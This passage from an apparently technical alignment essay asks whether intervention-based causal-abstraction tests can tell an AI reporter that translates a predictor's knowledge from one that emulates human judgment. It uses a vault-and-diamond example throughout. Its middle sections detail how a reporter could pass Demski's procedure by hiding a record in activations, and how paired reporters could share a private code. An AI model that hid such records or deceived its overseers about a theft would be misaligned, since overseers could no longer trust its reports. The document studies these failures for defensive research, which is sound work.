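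The translating map now has to compute D from K and R, as 1 if exactly one of them is 1. K, previously left over, is now part of the diamond's cell. Setting that cell includes setting K = 1 and R = 1, which means an empty vault with a screen up. This counts as do(D = 0), but the image always shows a diamond. The translating map's worst mismatch therefore rises from 0.02 to 1, although the network encodes the same information as before. Even with an honest inspection in the human model, the two maps then have the same worst mismatch.

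### Does everything implement every computation?

Philosophers faced a version of this problem decades ago. Under an early account, a physical system implements a computation if some mapping takes the system's states to the computation's states and its transitions to the computation's transitions. Hilary Putnam in 1988 and John Searle in 1992 argued that this condition is far too easy to satisfy. They reasoned that with enough freedom in the mapping, almost anything implements almost any computation, so we learn nothing about a brain by saying that it computes something. David Chalmers replied that the system must also divide into parts whose causal relations match those among the parts of the computation.

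Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, spell out Chalmers's idea with causal models. On their account, a system implements a computation if the computation is a constructive abstraction of the system after a change of coordinates from some admissible class. They recognise that the theorem by Sutter and colleagues is an even stronger triviality argument, because it shows that implementation is trivial even given the causal structure, if any change of coordinates is allowed.

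They largely accept it. If all we want from a causal account is control and answers to questions about what would happen if things were different, even a contrived map supplies both. They keep this as a minimal notion of implementation, but deny that every true claim of implementation is explanatory. We rarely want to understand only a fixed set of one system's behaviours. We have seen a small sample of what it does and want to know how it will behave on new cases or after more training, and the task itself usually has no sharp boundary. Suppose a child is shown a pair of shapes and a pair of faces, and can tell whether both pairs match or both don't. If we explain this by saying that she compares the items within each pair and then compares the results, we expect her to manage with arrows as well. A map that reflects how the system works should support predictions like this, unlike a contrived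 one.

Some evidence supports this. An alignment map that Sutter and colleagues trained on sentences with one set of names had low accuracy on sentences with another set. Geiger and colleagues also cite work in which variables located by linear maps helped to predict whether a language model would handle variants of a task, such as one with prices in Turkish lira. Flexible reversible networks did learn the contrived maps for most of the algorithms that Sutter and colleagues tried, so Geiger and colleagues go too far in saying that they could not. Contrived maps can also generalise to new combinations of familiar names, so the test has to use cases that differ from the training data in the right way, for instance by including new names.

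The vault's emulating map generalises very well. It is a short rule about how things look, so it would work for a new diamond, a different screen or another vault. It also correctly predicts what people will say about footage they have never seen, because their answers depend on how things look. Testing on new inputs exposes a map that has memorised its answers, but this one has not. It breaks down only when the new case involves an effect that the screen does not forge, such as a hand on the pedestal. It then fails the generalisation test for the same reason it failed the interventional criterion.

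Geiger and colleagues also use an account on which an internal state represents a property if it carries information about the property, the system uses that information for its task, and the state can misrepresent the property. The value of max(D', K), on which the emulating map relies, meets all three conditions for representing the presence of a diamond. When it is 1, a diamond is there with probability 0.998, and when it is 0, there is none. The predictor uses it to forecast the image. It misrepresents the diamond's presence when a screen stands in front of an empty pedestal. D' also meets the three conditions.

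However, we can call that state wrong about the diamond only if we have already decided that it represents the diamond and not the appearance of one. Geiger and colleagues note the more general problem that if we always choose the computation that fits a system best, the system can never misrepresent anything, because we can redescribe each apparent error as the correct value of a slightly different variable. So to speak of error, it seems we must sometimes prefer an abstraction that fits less well. They suggest that one reason to prefer it is that the larger system treats certain results as mistakes and tends to correct them. For example, an owner who opens the vault and finds it empty can take back what she said about the diamond, but only if the thief has not left a replica.

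## Letting the reporter define the interventions

The vault's AI model is a short list of variables and mechanisms, so overwriting D' is equivalent to removing the diamond. A trained network instead uses activations, the numbers it computes on the way to a prediction, and changing some of them might not correspond to any change in the world that the network represents. We therefore have to decide where to intervene before we can ask whether a map commutes with an intervention.

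An intervention on the real world has no effect on a network that receives no information about it. *ELK Thought Dump* (Demski, 2022) describes a predictor that receives observations of someone pushing over the first domino in a row and predicts that nothing will interfere with the rest. If someone then secretly holds up the last domino, the predictor still forecasts that it will fall. Its internal state is unchanged, so every map that reads that state gives the same answers as before. The paired runs of Resani and Shi avoid this problem because do(a) means setting an action in a simulator, and the network receives that action as an input.

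We can also change the activations directly. *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) does this in language models that reason in hidden vectors instead of words. It treats each vector as a variable in a causal model, replaces one with a different vector, runs the later steps, and checks which answer the network now supports. This kind of experiment can show which steps the answer depends on, but not whether the replacement has a meaning in human terms or what that meaning is.

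The interventional criterion requires a change to the world as the network represents it. After do(D = 0), the network should reason as if someone had taken the diamond away.

### Computing against the arrows

Demski starts from counterfactual correspondence, where two systems correspond if a change to one has consequences that mirror those of the matching change to the other. Demski uses this idea to say which computations a physical object carries out, a question that Putnam, Searle and Chalmers disputed. Demski also long believed that it explained what it takes for a belief to correspond to reality. The match can be approximate, because people can be wrong about causes and still mean something by their words. Demski suggests averaging the mismatch over the causal models that people consider possible.

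The simplest way to apply this to a network is to look for a part of it whose causal structure matches that of the human model. Some computer models have such a part. For example, a program that simulates a hurricane might store the air pressure at each location in a separate place in memory, so that changing one stored value affects the others much as a change in pressure would affect the storm. If every network worked like this, we could find where a predictor represents a hurricane by searching for computations that behave like one.

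Demski's counterexample compares two ways of sampling from the same Bayes net. Forward sampling draws each variable after its causes. Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) starts with arbitrary values and repeatedly redraws each variable given the current values of the others.

The vault's diamond and image are enough to show the difference. Suppose we keep the earlier probabilities but treat the screen as part of the camera's mechanism, so that an empty vault produces an image of a diamond 2 per cent of the time. A forward sampler draws D' and then draws C' given D'. A simple Markov chain alternates between redrawing D' given C' and redrawing C' given D'. In the long run, the two methods produce any given combination of diamond and image at the same rate. But in half of its steps, the Markov chain redraws the diamond based on the image, so the image influences the diamond within the computation.

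Suppose we now hold the number that stores C' at a fixed value. The probability that D' = 1 becomes:

| Change | In the world being modelled | Forward sampler | Markov chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Image held at 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.998 |
| Image held at 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |

A translating map reads D' from the correct place in both programs, but in the Markov chain its answer follows the image almost exactly as the feed-reading map's does. A test that overwrites activations would reject both maps, and would be wrong to reject the translating one. Overwriting C' once, without holding it fixed, has no lasting effect, because the chain soon redraws C' and drifts back to its usual frequencies.

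To make the Markov chain reason as if someone had spliced a diamond into the feed, we have to hold C' at 1 and also change the rule for D', so that it is redrawn with probability 0.9 regardless of the image. This intervenes on the Bayes net that the program reasons about, and we can only do it if we know how the program reasons. The problem probably also arises outside MCMC. A predictor that receives camera footage has to infer what is in the room from the footage, so at least part of its computation probably runs from effects to causes.

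### Asking for a different answer

Demski's next proposal gives the reporter the task of finding the change. The reporter must answer questions from the predictor's state, and it must also be able to modify the predictor so that it reasons as if some answer had been different. The Alignment Research Center awarded the idea a prize in its contest, as the only entry of its kind, and set it out as a procedure:

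1. Take a case from the data and let a person question the reporter about it.
2. Choose a question and an answer that differs from the reporter's, either at random or at the person's suggestion. For example, change "yes, the diamond is there" to "no".
3. Find the smallest change to the predictor's state that makes the reporter give the new answer.
4. Recompute everything downstream of the change in the predictor's computation.
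5. Ask the reporter further questions about the new state.
6. Ask the person whether the answers are plausible, given the change.

Nobody tells the reporter about the change, and it has to answer each question from the new state alone, without access to its earlier answers. The person only needs to know what should follow if one fact were different, not what really happened in the vault. Demski expects a plausible story to be some evidence in favor of the reporter that produces it, but does not treat the human model as the final authority, since the aim is to learn things that people don't know.

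To see why a plain emulating reporter fails, suppose that in the human model, only a theft can remove the diamond and the footage always shows whether it is there. On an ordinary day, with the diamond in place, the person asks for a change that makes the reporter answer "no diamond". An emulating reporter infers everything from the footage, so it gives this answer only if the footage shows an empty pedestal. The smallest suitable change therefore edits the footage. When the person then asks whether there has been a theft, the reporter infers one from the empty pedestal and answers "yes".

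The person expected "no", because an intervention on the diamond does not change its causes. For a translating reporter, changing the variable for the diamond is enough. After recomputing, the image shows no diamond and the variable for theft keeps its value, so all three answers agree with the human model.

The person can make the request harder by asking for a state in which the diamond is missing but the footage is unchanged. A reporter that looks only at the footage has no state in which it would report both. If someone else made the change, this reporter would say that the diamond was safe. The person would know that this was wrong, however elaborate the scenario, because they had specified the theft. Ordinary training data rarely offer this advantage, because people cannot label a theft that they failed to notice.

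The advantage disappears if the reporter has its own meaning for "diamond". The scene-reading map, which was exact in the two-variable human model, also passes this procedure. It reports a diamond when the vault is empty and the screen is up. The smallest change that reverses its answer is lowering the screen, after which the image shows an empty vault and the person has no reason to object. The translating map reports "no diamond, but an image of one" before any change, which a person who has never heard of screens would find implausible. Because the procedure defines each change through the reporter's answers, the reporter again chooses the intervention map.

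Step 4 can also reintroduce the problem of computations that run against the arrows. Suppose we overwrite D' with 0 in the Markov chain while the image still shows a diamond. If the chain next redraws D', it restores the diamond with probability 0.998. The variables downstream in the computation can differ from those downstream in the world. The Alignment Research Center acknowledges that the procedure makes most sense when the predictor literally performs inference in a Bayes net. Demski would ask the reporter to alter the predictor's reasoning, which would avoid the problem, but does not explain how to make the alteration.

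### Scattered answers and hidden records

The Alignment Research Center gave two counterexamples. In one, no small set of the predictor's variables determines the answer to a given question. The predictor might keep a list of claims about the world in an internal language, adding each claim when it infers it. Where it stores a claim about the diamond then depends on which other claims it added and in what order. A translating reporter has to search the whole list, and its answer may depend on many entries.

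An example shows how this affects step 3. Suppose that 1,001 yes-or-no entries bear on whether the diamond is there, all of them indicate that it is, and a translating reporter answers according to the majority. The smallest change that reverses its answer alters 501 entries. The other 500 still indicate a diamond, so the predictor's representation of the vault is now inconsistent, and what the predictor computes from it may not resemble a world without the diamond. A larger, more consistent change would work better, but the rule requires the smallest.

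In the other counterexample, the reporter checks one part of the predictor's state. As long as that part looks normal, the reporter emulates a person who has seen the footage. If someone has altered that part, the reporter decodes the alteration as a record of the requested change and emulates the same person answering questions about that change. Demski had described much the same reporter, which mostly ignores the predictor and uses a section of it to record what people have asked for.

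This reporter passes the whole procedure. With 1,000 possible yes-or-no questions, a record can use ten entries to identify the question, one to give the requested answer and one to mark that a record is present. The search for the smallest change selects the record because it takes 12 entries, whereas a real change to the diamond takes 501. The reporter's answers then reflect everything the person knows and are as coherent as the person's own. During normal use nobody alters these entries, and the reporter again says the diamond is safe when a theft has been hidden.

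Friedl and colleagues proved their impossibility result for training that depends only on an agent's behaviour. Demski's procedure also uses the predictor's internal state, so that result does not settle whether the procedure can work. The hidden record shows that access to the state is not enough if the reporter can decide what a change to that state means.

### Keeping the record out

Demski noticed that the bad reporter can be identified because it always reads its instructions from the same place, while a translating reporter reads different parts of the predictor for different questions. Demski asked whether this difference could be used to repair the proposal but did not work out how.

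One difficulty is that the bad reporter could scatter its record, or change the record's location from case to case according to a rule. Another is that a translating reporter may also have to read from many places, some of them for nearly every question. In the predictor that keeps a list of claims, a translating reporter couldn't work under any fixed rule about where to read. The reporter therefore has to choose where to read as it goes, and a bad reporter can use the same freedom.

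A reporter can protect its record by copying it, even if we add random noise to the changed state, which might otherwise erase the record, and repeat this many times to penalise reporters whose answers become much less stable than on ordinary cases. In the example with 1,001 entries, storing each of the record's 12 entries 21 times takes 252 changes, about half as many as the real change needs. If noise flips one entry in ten, a reporter that uses the majority of the copies misreads the record less than once in 50,000 times. The translating reporter does much worse, because noise turns a majority of 501 to 500 back into the old answer about half the time.

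Combining noise with a penalty on the size of the change limits how many copies the reporter can make. This works if a real change is small, as it is when a single variable represents the diamond. If the predictor represents the diamond across many variables, a well-protected record can still incur a smaller penalty than a real change.

A reporter might also do without a secret record by making the change visible. If asked to make the diamond go missing, it could alter the predicted scene so that the camera shows a thief carrying the diamond away. Simply emulating human judgment then gives the right answers. A penalty on large changes discourages this, but only if it outweighs what the reporter gains by looking consistent. Requiring the footage to stay the same blocks this more directly.

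We could also have one reporter make the change and an independently trained one answer the questions. If the second reporter cannot read the first one's code, it answers from the footage and contradicts the person. The contradiction shows only that at least one of the two is emulating, so training would have to penalise both, and would work only if translating reporters were penalised less often across many pairings. However, reporters with similar training might learn similar codes, or a capable one might decipher another's. The Alignment Research Center's objection to requiring several reporters to agree also applies here, because comparing reporters can help only if some of them already translate.

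The most promising combination uses an idea from another prize-winning entry, by Adam Jermyn and Nicholas Schiefer, who proposed compressing the predictor's state so that it can still be used to answer questions but not to reconstruct the observations. One reporter would make its change in the full state, a compressor would discard whatever does not help answer questions, and a second reporter would see only the result. This should remove any record unrelated to the vault.

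A hidden record might survive if the first reporter encodes it in changes that do affect the prediction. Training all the parts together would also reward them for getting messages through. Compression could fail too, because the shortest useful description of the state may be a description of what a person would believe about it, though the Alignment Research Center is unsure whether a compressor could compute such a description in practice. These repairs make a hidden record harder to send, which may matter for a real system with limited capacity, but none of them rules it out.

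### Reporters that edit language models

Researchers have since built reporters for real networks. In *LatentQA*, Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024) fine-tuned a language model to answer open-ended questions about another model's activations. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained such reporters on a wider mix of tasks and tested them on unfamiliar ones, including recovering secret words from models trained to hide them.

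These systems have shown a form of emulation that *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) calls text inversion. The reporter reconstructs the text the model was reading and answers from that text alone. Its answers can be as good as those of a reporter that reads the model's own conclusions, so ordinary scores do not distinguish the two. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) raises the same concern about LatentQA. The reconstructed text plays the role of the vault's footage, but the reporter draws its own conclusions from it and need not copy a person's.

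Some of these reporters can also be used to change the network. In LatentQA, the reporter supplies a differentiable loss that measures how far its answer is from a chosen one, and gradient descent on this loss adjusts the model to bring the two closer. This resembles step 3, except that step 3 searches for the smallest change.

*Interpreting Diffusion Model Activations in Natural Language* (2026) applies a reporter to an image generator. The reporter answers questions about the finished image from activations partway through generation, even when a picture decoded at the same stage hardly shows the relevant details. This is some evidence that the reporter does more than describe what a viewer would see at that stage. Altering the network components that ranked highest for an attribute also changed that attribute in the finished image.

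The procedure most similar to Demski's comes from the AI company Anthropic. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained two language models together. One turns an activation into a written description, and the other turns the description back into an activation. To intervene, the researchers edit the description, convert both versions into activations, and add the difference, scaled to a chosen strength, to the original model's activation. The original model then continues from the modified activation.

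The researchers first tried this on a couplet whose opening line ends in "grab it". The description indicated that Claude Opus 4.6 was planning to rhyme with "rabbit". They replaced "rabbit" with "mouse", "habit" with "house" and "carrot" with "cheese" throughout the description. With a strong enough edit, the model stopped ending the couplet with "rabbit", but the change succeeded only about half the time and some of the new lines were odd. The researchers had also written many of the consequences into the edit, whereas Demski's procedure would change one answer and leave the consequences to the predictor.

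A second experiment comes nearer to that. The user asked for a random odd number, but the instructions at the start of the prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones, and the model nearly always gave an even number. The researchers edited the descriptions so that even numbers incurred a penalty instead of a reward, and changed the activation at a single point in the prompt. The model then gave odd numbers much more often than before, and more often than after a random change. The edit did not give odd numbers as the new answer, so the model seems to have inferred that answer from the changed belief.

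In both experiments, the researchers judged the change by what the model wrote next, which they could do because the couplet and the number are visible in its output. For a hidden theft, the only sign might be the reporter's answers to further questions, and a reporter could use a hidden record to prepare those answers.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked whether their two models were communicating in a private code. They paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their bullet points and translated them into French, and the activations rebuilt from the altered text were only slightly less accurate. If the models had used a code that relied on exact wording, accuracy should have fallen much more. However, in some early runs, before the researchers started training both models on ordinary summaries first, the descriptions degenerated into garbled text while the reconstructions kept improving.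 Training for reconstruction alone can therefore produce a code that people cannot read. The checks on altered text test for hidden messages in the descriptions, while the record in the Alignment Research Center's counterexample would be in the activations.

Reading activations also does not reliably improve predictions about the effects of changes. In a 2026 evaluation, Anthropic gave AI agents a transcript of a model's behaviour and a proposed change, and asked how likely the change was to alter the behaviour. Some agents could also inspect the model's activations up to five times, using one of three tools. All three tools had helped in earlier investigations of specially trained models, but here agents with a tool predicted no better than agents with only the transcript. The agents could only read the activations, so the evaluation did not test whether editing them would have helped.

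## How gaps and mistakes in the human model change the result

An interventional criterion compares a map with the human model, so its results depend on what that model contains. The model may have a gap, such as the missing screen, or a mistake, such as a false belief about what a drug does. Filling a gap can make the translating map exact and rule out an emulating map that used to pass. A mistake can do the reverse, making the translating map inexact and letting an emulating map pass.

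### What the criterion takes as given

To work out what should follow from a change, someone has to supply several things about the human model besides its probabilities:

- Its variables. If the human model contains only the diamond and the image, the scene-reading map is an exact abstraction, because nothing in the model separates a diamond from the look of one.
- The direction of its arrows. Suppose a person has the arrow between diamond and image backwards, so that an image appears with probability 0.902 and D = C. This model fits the recorded images just as well, but it predicts that splicing a picture into the feed puts a diamond in the vault. After do(C' = 1), the feed-reading map agrees with that prediction and the translating map does not.
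- The form of its mechanisms. Suppose a person knows about tampering but thinks that it blanks the picture, so that an image of a diamond requires a diamond and no tampering. Only one of the four combinations then produces an image, whereas three of the four do in the AI model. However we match D' and K with the diamond and tampering, the result fails to commute, so the criterion rejects even the correct match.
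- Which mechanisms stay put when another changes. Suppose the motor that raises the screen also opens a trapdoor under the pedestal, and the owner doesn't know. After the screen goes up, she still expects a diamond with probability of about 0.9. The translating map correctly gives 0, and the scene-reading map gives 1, which is much closer to her expectation. Sometimes separate changes may not even make sense. Beckers and colleagues ask what it would mean, under the ideal gas law, to change the temperature of a gas while holding its pressure and volume constant.
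- Which fine-grained events count as changing which variable. Definitions of abstraction have to specify the allowed interventions, as *Neural Causal Abstractions* points out. In the vault, counting the screen as a forced image exposed the emulating maps, while counting it as nothing slightly favoured them.

Nobody has a complete and accurate causal model of the real world. According to *Causality in the human niche* (2025), people often learn and use incomplete and approximate causal models, which can still guide action usefully. But a model that is good enough for everyday action may be a poor standard for judging a map, because the most informative interventions create situations that people rarely meet.

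### Adding the missing variable

Suppose we give the human model a variable T for tampering, which occurs with probability 0.02. A diamond is present with probability 0.9, and the image follows C = max(D, T). The translating map now sets D = D', T = K and C = C'. The two models match variable for variable, so the map commutes exactly with every intervention.

The scene-reading map no longer passes. It already uses both D' and K for the diamond, and Geiger and colleagues require a separate, non-empty cell for each human variable, so T must be assigned something else. This could be a variable unrelated to the vault, such as the last digits of the air temperature, with T = 1 for 2 per cent of their values. On undisturbed cases, the joint distribution is then within 0.004 of the human model's. But the human model also predicts an image under do(D = 0, T = 1), meaning tampering without a diamond.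 Under the scene-reading map, D = 0 means there is neither a diamond nor a screen, so the camera always shows an empty vault. Choosing a different variable for T doesn't help, because the map sets D = 1 in every scene that would produce an image.

An emulating map that samples from the human posterior fails for another reason. It needs information about the image to set both D and T, so its cells would overlap.

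But the new variable allows a different wrong map. Diamonds and tampering have the same effect in the mechanism C = max(D, T), so a map can swap them by setting D = K and T = D'. This map reports a diamond when there is a screen, and tampering when there is a diamond. It fits the image mechanism exactly, and it would satisfy a deterministic definition that lets us pair the two models' backgrounds freely.

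Base rates rule out the swapped map, because a person expects diamonds 90 per cent of the time and tampering 2 per cent, and the map reverses these figures. The map also disagrees with someone watching the feed in 88 per cent of cases, so the observational criterion easily detects it, although that criterion cannot detect emulation. But if an engineer balanced the test cases so that diamonds and screens were equally common, and the person's expectations matched, the swapped map would fit all the probabilities. An inspection would still expose it, because the map counts do(D' = 0, K = 1) as putting a diamond in the vault and removing the tampering. The human model therefore predicts that a hand will find a diamond, but the hand finds nothing.

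Filling one gap also leaves others open. Suppose the AI model contains another variable, K2, for an attack on the camera's memory that no person knows about. The attack has probability 0.001, and the image shows a diamond if any of D', K and K2 is 1. If T stands only for screens, a map can translate screens correctly and still set D = max(D', K2). This map is exact if the person has estimated the probability of a diamond from images and there is no inspection, but it reports a diamond whenever the unknown attack occurs.

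If T stands for tampering of any kind, the translating map can put both K and K2 in T's cell. Given matching probabilities, the map is then exact, even though nobody understands how the attack works. The person needs only the general idea that something might make the camera show what isn't there. But the map that counts the attack as a diamond is almost as good, because it respects the image mechanism and its joint distribution is within 0.001 of the human model's. Including T therefore does not determine where K2 belongs. Someone has to know that corrupting the memory counts as tampering, or the model has to include an effect, like the inspection, that the attack cannot fake.

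### When a mechanism is wrong

Suppose a person believes that lowering a fever shortens the infection that causes it. Little evidence supports this belief. The review *Antipyretic Use in Noncritically Ill Patients With Fever* describes a trial in which 60 volunteers received a cold virus and then aspirin, acetaminophen, ibuprofen or a placebo. Aspirin and acetaminophen weakened the antibody response and worsened nasal symptoms. Volunteers who took them also tended to shed virus for longer, though this difference was not statistically significant. The review *Let fever do its job* reports that neither acetaminophen nor ibuprofen improved survival in randomised trials of critically ill patients.

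It is less clear whether the drugs prolong illness. *Postvaccination Fever Response Rates in Children* cites a systematic review which found that they could shorten fever in malaria and viral diseases without prolonging the disease. It also cites studies that found a trend towards longer illness.

For simplicity, let the drug remove the fever and leave the infection exactly as it was. The numbers are again invented. On the third day of an illness, the AI model has these variables:

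- V' is 1 if the virus is still present, which has probability 0.6.
- G' is 1 if the patient has taken the drug. Nobody in the records has.
- F' is 1 if the patient has a fever. Its mechanism is F' = V' × (1 − G').
- S' is 1 if the patient seems better. Its mechanism is S' = 1 − F'.

The human model has three variables: the drug (G), fever (F) and recovery (R). An untreated patient has a fever with probability 0.6, the drug removes it, and R = 1 − F. Every map below sets G = G' and F = F'. The translating map sets R = 1 − V', so a patient has recovered when the virus is gone. Another map sets R = S', which reads "recovered" as "seems better". The table gives the probability of recovery:

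| Change in the AI model | Counts as | Human model | Translating map | "Seems better" map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | nothing | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| do(G' = 1) | do(G = 1) | 1 | 0.4 | 1 |
| do(F' = 0) | do(F = 0) | 1 | 0.4 | 1 |
| do(F' = 1) | do(F = 1) | 0 | 0.4 | 0 |

The "seems better" map also commutes with all the other interventions, so it is an exact abstraction. It is an emulating map, since a person who finds no fever concludes that the patient has recovered. No faithful map can be an exact abstraction here, because it must translate giving the drug as giving the drug, and the drug does not remove the virus. Interventions therefore break the tie between the maps in favour of distortion, whereas in the vault example they broke it in favour of translation.

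Adding an effect that only real recovery has helps less here than it did in the vault. Suppose a swab test is negative exactly when the virus is gone, and the person expects a negative swab exactly when the patient has recovered. After the drug, the person expects recovery and a negative swab. In 60 per cent of cases, the translating map gives neither, and the "seems better" map gives recovery with a positive swab. Both maps therefore have a worst mismatch of 0.6, whereas the inspection in the vault gave worst mismatches of 0.02 and 1.

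The translating map does better on combined interventions that override the mistaken mechanism, such as one that sets both the fever and the recovery. The other map does better on some interventions that forge the swab result. The outcome is less favourable than in the vault example because the person's mistake matters in 60 per cent of treated cases, while the missing screen mattered in only 2 per cent of empty vaults.

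Experience may not correct the mistake. *Unintended Consequences* (2026) models an agent who assigns probabilities to several causal models. It defines a steady state in which the agent's best action produces feedback that the agent's beliefs can explain. Someone who gives the drug sees the temperature fall and the patient perk up, as expected.

Human labels have the same effect. If the person also judges treated patients by their temperature, an AI that can detect the virus can learn to copy the person's errors. Friedl and colleagues mention that inference from an imperfect subjective model is one source of the learnable mistakes that favour evaluation simulators.

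Jenner similarly writes in *Good ontologies induce commutative diagrams* that people's model of the world commutes only roughly with how the world changes over time, and that the reason to use an AI's model is to improve on it.

### Relaxing the requirement

The simplest remedy is to tolerate mismatch up to a cutoff. In the vault example, a cutoff can separate translation from emulation once the human model includes the inspection. No cutoff works in the fever example, because any cutoff loose enough to accept the translating map also accepts the "seems better" map. Tolerance therefore works only if the person's mistakes cause less mismatch than emulation does, and choosing the cutoff requires some idea of how large those mistakes are. Training must also stop penalising mismatch below the cutoff, because a process that keeps minimising it will still end up with the distorting map when that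 map fits better.

A single number also combines the map's errors with the person's. One could try to separate them by finding a corrected human model that is an exact abstraction of the AI model, then measuring how far the person's actual model departs from it. Beckers and colleagues examine when an approximate abstraction can be split this way into an exact abstraction and an approximation, and their results concern how difficult that is to determine. The split alone would not identify the right map, because the "seems better" map is exact without any correction.

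We could also require commuting only for interventions the person understands. In the fever example with the swab, this could mean dropping the interventions whose predicted outcome depends on the belief about fever and recovery, and keeping those that fix both fever and recovery. The translating map is then exact, while the "seems better" map gets the swab wrong in up to 60 per cent of cases. Without the swab, both maps pass the remaining tests.

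This option requires people to know which of their beliefs to distrust. *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* (2026) recorded people thinking aloud while they worked out the rules of unfamiliar games. In 144 attempts, players said 79 times that they did not understand a rule, and 15 times they accepted a conclusion that conflicted with the real mechanism. One player thought a shape had to enter another shape before its length could change, but clicking on its endpoint was enough.

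An admitted gap is easy to leave out of a test, but a false conclusion is hard to exclude because the person believes it. The players later corrected 11 of the 15, but they could try things and see what happened, which is much harder with a hidden theft. The counts also leave out anything players misunderstood without saying so. Another problem with restricting the test is that it removes the interventions people do not understand, and emulation is most dangerous in those situations.

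A human model can sometimes represent the effect of something it leaves out as chance. Someone who has never heard of screens can still allow that the camera occasionally shows a diamond in an empty vault. If she sets the probability of such a false image at 0.02 and the probability of a diamond at 0.9, the translating map is exact even though K is left over. The scene-reading map now has a mismatch of 0.02, because it never produces a false image after do(D = 0).

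However, the person has to get the rate of false images right, and cannot work it out from a record of images. For example, if diamonds had probability 0.8 and 51 per cent of empty vaults produced a false image, images of a diamond would still appear with probability 0.902. The advantage over the scene-reading map is also small, so a modest error in the rate can eliminate it.

A fixed rate also fails if the hidden cause depends on something else. *Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations* treats an intervention on a coarse variable as a random choice among the fine-grained interventions it covers, so lost detail becomes noise. In the paper's example, claims succeed 90 per cent of the time on one of two cheap insurance plans and 10 per cent of the time on the other. One company sells the better plan four times as often as the worse one, and a second company does the reverse.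 Claims on a cheap plan therefore succeed 74 per cent of the time for the first company's customers and 26 per cent for the second's.

In the vault, a thief who always puts up a screen creates the same kind of dependence, because screens are then rare overall but certain after a theft. A planner that searches for good-looking footage would also favour putting up screens, and could make them far more common than the person estimates.

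Demski's proposal in *ELK Thought Dump* to average the mismatch over several causal models is a reply to mistaken causal beliefs. Each model counts in proportion to the probability that people give it, so a reporter whose account fits only improbable models is probably a bad one. In the fever example, suppose the person gives probability q to the belief that lowering the fever brings recovery, and 1 − q to the truth, that the drug has no effect on recovery. After do(G' = 1), without the swab, the average mismatches are:

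- translating map: 0.6q
- "seems better" map: 0.6(1 − q)

The translating map scores better if q is below one half, so the person must think the truth more likely than the mistake but need not be sure of it. Giving the drug and watching the thermometer will not change q, because both beliefs predict that the fever will fall. Averaging also gives no weight to models that nobody has thought of. If none of the person's models of the camera includes the attack on its memory, averaging cannot penalize a map that mistakes the attack for a diamond.

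The most thorough remedy is to correct the human model first. Once the person learns that the drug has no effect on the virus, the translating map becomes exact, and the "seems better" map is wrong for 60 per cent of treated patients. Christiano and colleagues consider doing this on a large scale, with AI assistants that help people to do science much faster, but they worry about how much computation it would take. A network that predicts how proteins fold may take much less computation to train than one that can also explain why a particular protein folds as it does. Assistants able to teach people everything the predictor has learned might likewise need far more computation than the predictor, whereas Christiano and colleagues want a method that needs only a little more.

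Christiano and colleagues also consider having people adopt whichever model a search finds predicts best, even if people could not have discovered it through science. That model might not contain familiar variables such as "diamond", in which case people could use it to predict footage but not to answer questions about diamonds. Christiano and colleagues hope that people who examined the model might recognise which parts correspond to everyday things much faster than they could have discovered the model. However, they still want an account of how people would know that a correspondence is right. Without one, the search for a reporter might again produce an emulating map.

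An interventional test can work with a much narrower correction. In the fever example, the person needs to learn only that the drug does not affect the virus, not how the virus works.

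## Where knowledge of the human's mechanisms could come from

To run an interventional test on the vault, someone has to write down what the owner expects after each change, but her model of the vault is in her head. Engineers could try to recover it from her predictions about undisturbed cases, her choices, or her answers to "what if" questions. They also need to know what she refers to by "diamond".

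### Predictions about undisturbed cases

Predictions are the easiest evidence to collect. Suppose the owner writes down how likely she thinks each combination of diamond and image is. Two quite different causal models would lead her to write the same numbers:

- The diamond-first model is the human model from the earlier tests, in which the image copies the diamond (C = D).
- The image-first model reverses the arrow, so that the diamond copies the image (D = C).

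Both models give probability 0.902 to "diamond and image" and 0.098 to "neither". They come apart when someone intervenes:

| Change | Quantity | Diamond-first model | Image-first model |
|---|---|---|---|
| do(C = 1) | probability of a diamond | 0.902 | 1 |
| do(C = 0) | probability of a diamond | 0.902 | 0 |
| do(D = 1) | probability of an image | 1 | 0.902 |
| do(D = 0) | probability of an image | 0 | 0.902 |

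The feed-reading map matches the image-first model after either change to the feed. The translating map still assigns probability 0.900 to a diamond, which differs from that model by 0.1 after a splice and by 0.9 after a blanking. An engineer who had only the owner's predictions and guessed the wrong arrow would therefore reject the translation and keep the emulation.

Few people would hold the image-first model about a camera, but its mistake of treating a symptom as a cause is not strange. Someone who expects a fever drug to shorten an infection makes the same mistake.

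More predictions of the same kind do not help. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) sorts causal facts into three layers called seeing, doing and imagining. Seeing covers probabilities for undisturbed cases, doing covers probabilities after interventions, and imagining covers counterfactuals, such as whether a patient who took a drug and died would have lived without it. For a given causal model, a higher layer collapses to a lower one if every model that agrees with the given model on the lower layer also agrees with it on the higher.

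They prove in their causal hierarchy theorem that this almost never happens. Here "almost never" means that the models with any collapse form a set of measure zero, so a model drawn at random from a smooth distribution has probability zero of being one of them. The exceptions all concern the step from doing to imagining. In one of their examples, a variable copies a coin flip, and the results of all interventions settle every counterfactual. The diamond-first model has the same structure.

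Observational data alone never determine the effects of every intervention. For any causal model, Bareinboim and colleagues can construct another that gives the same probabilities for undisturbed cases but different ones for some intervention. If the variables depend on one another, the constructed model has a single background factor set them all. In the vault, that factor would produce a diamond and its image together, and changing either would not affect the other.

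The construction is more surprising when the variables are independent. Suppose half of all patients take a treatment, half recover, and the two are unrelated in the records. The treatment may do nothing, or a quarter of all patients may be people who would recover only with the treatment but never choose to take it. In the second case, treating everyone would raise recovery from a half to three quarters, although the records look the same in both cases. The vault test depends on such cases, because a forced image with an empty pedestal and no screen never occurs naturally.

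The theorem of Bareinboim and colleagues concerns the world and the data it produces, but it applies equally to a causal model in someone's head. Her predictions about undisturbed cases belong to the layer of seeing, so even a complete and accurate list of them doesn't determine what she would expect after an intervention.

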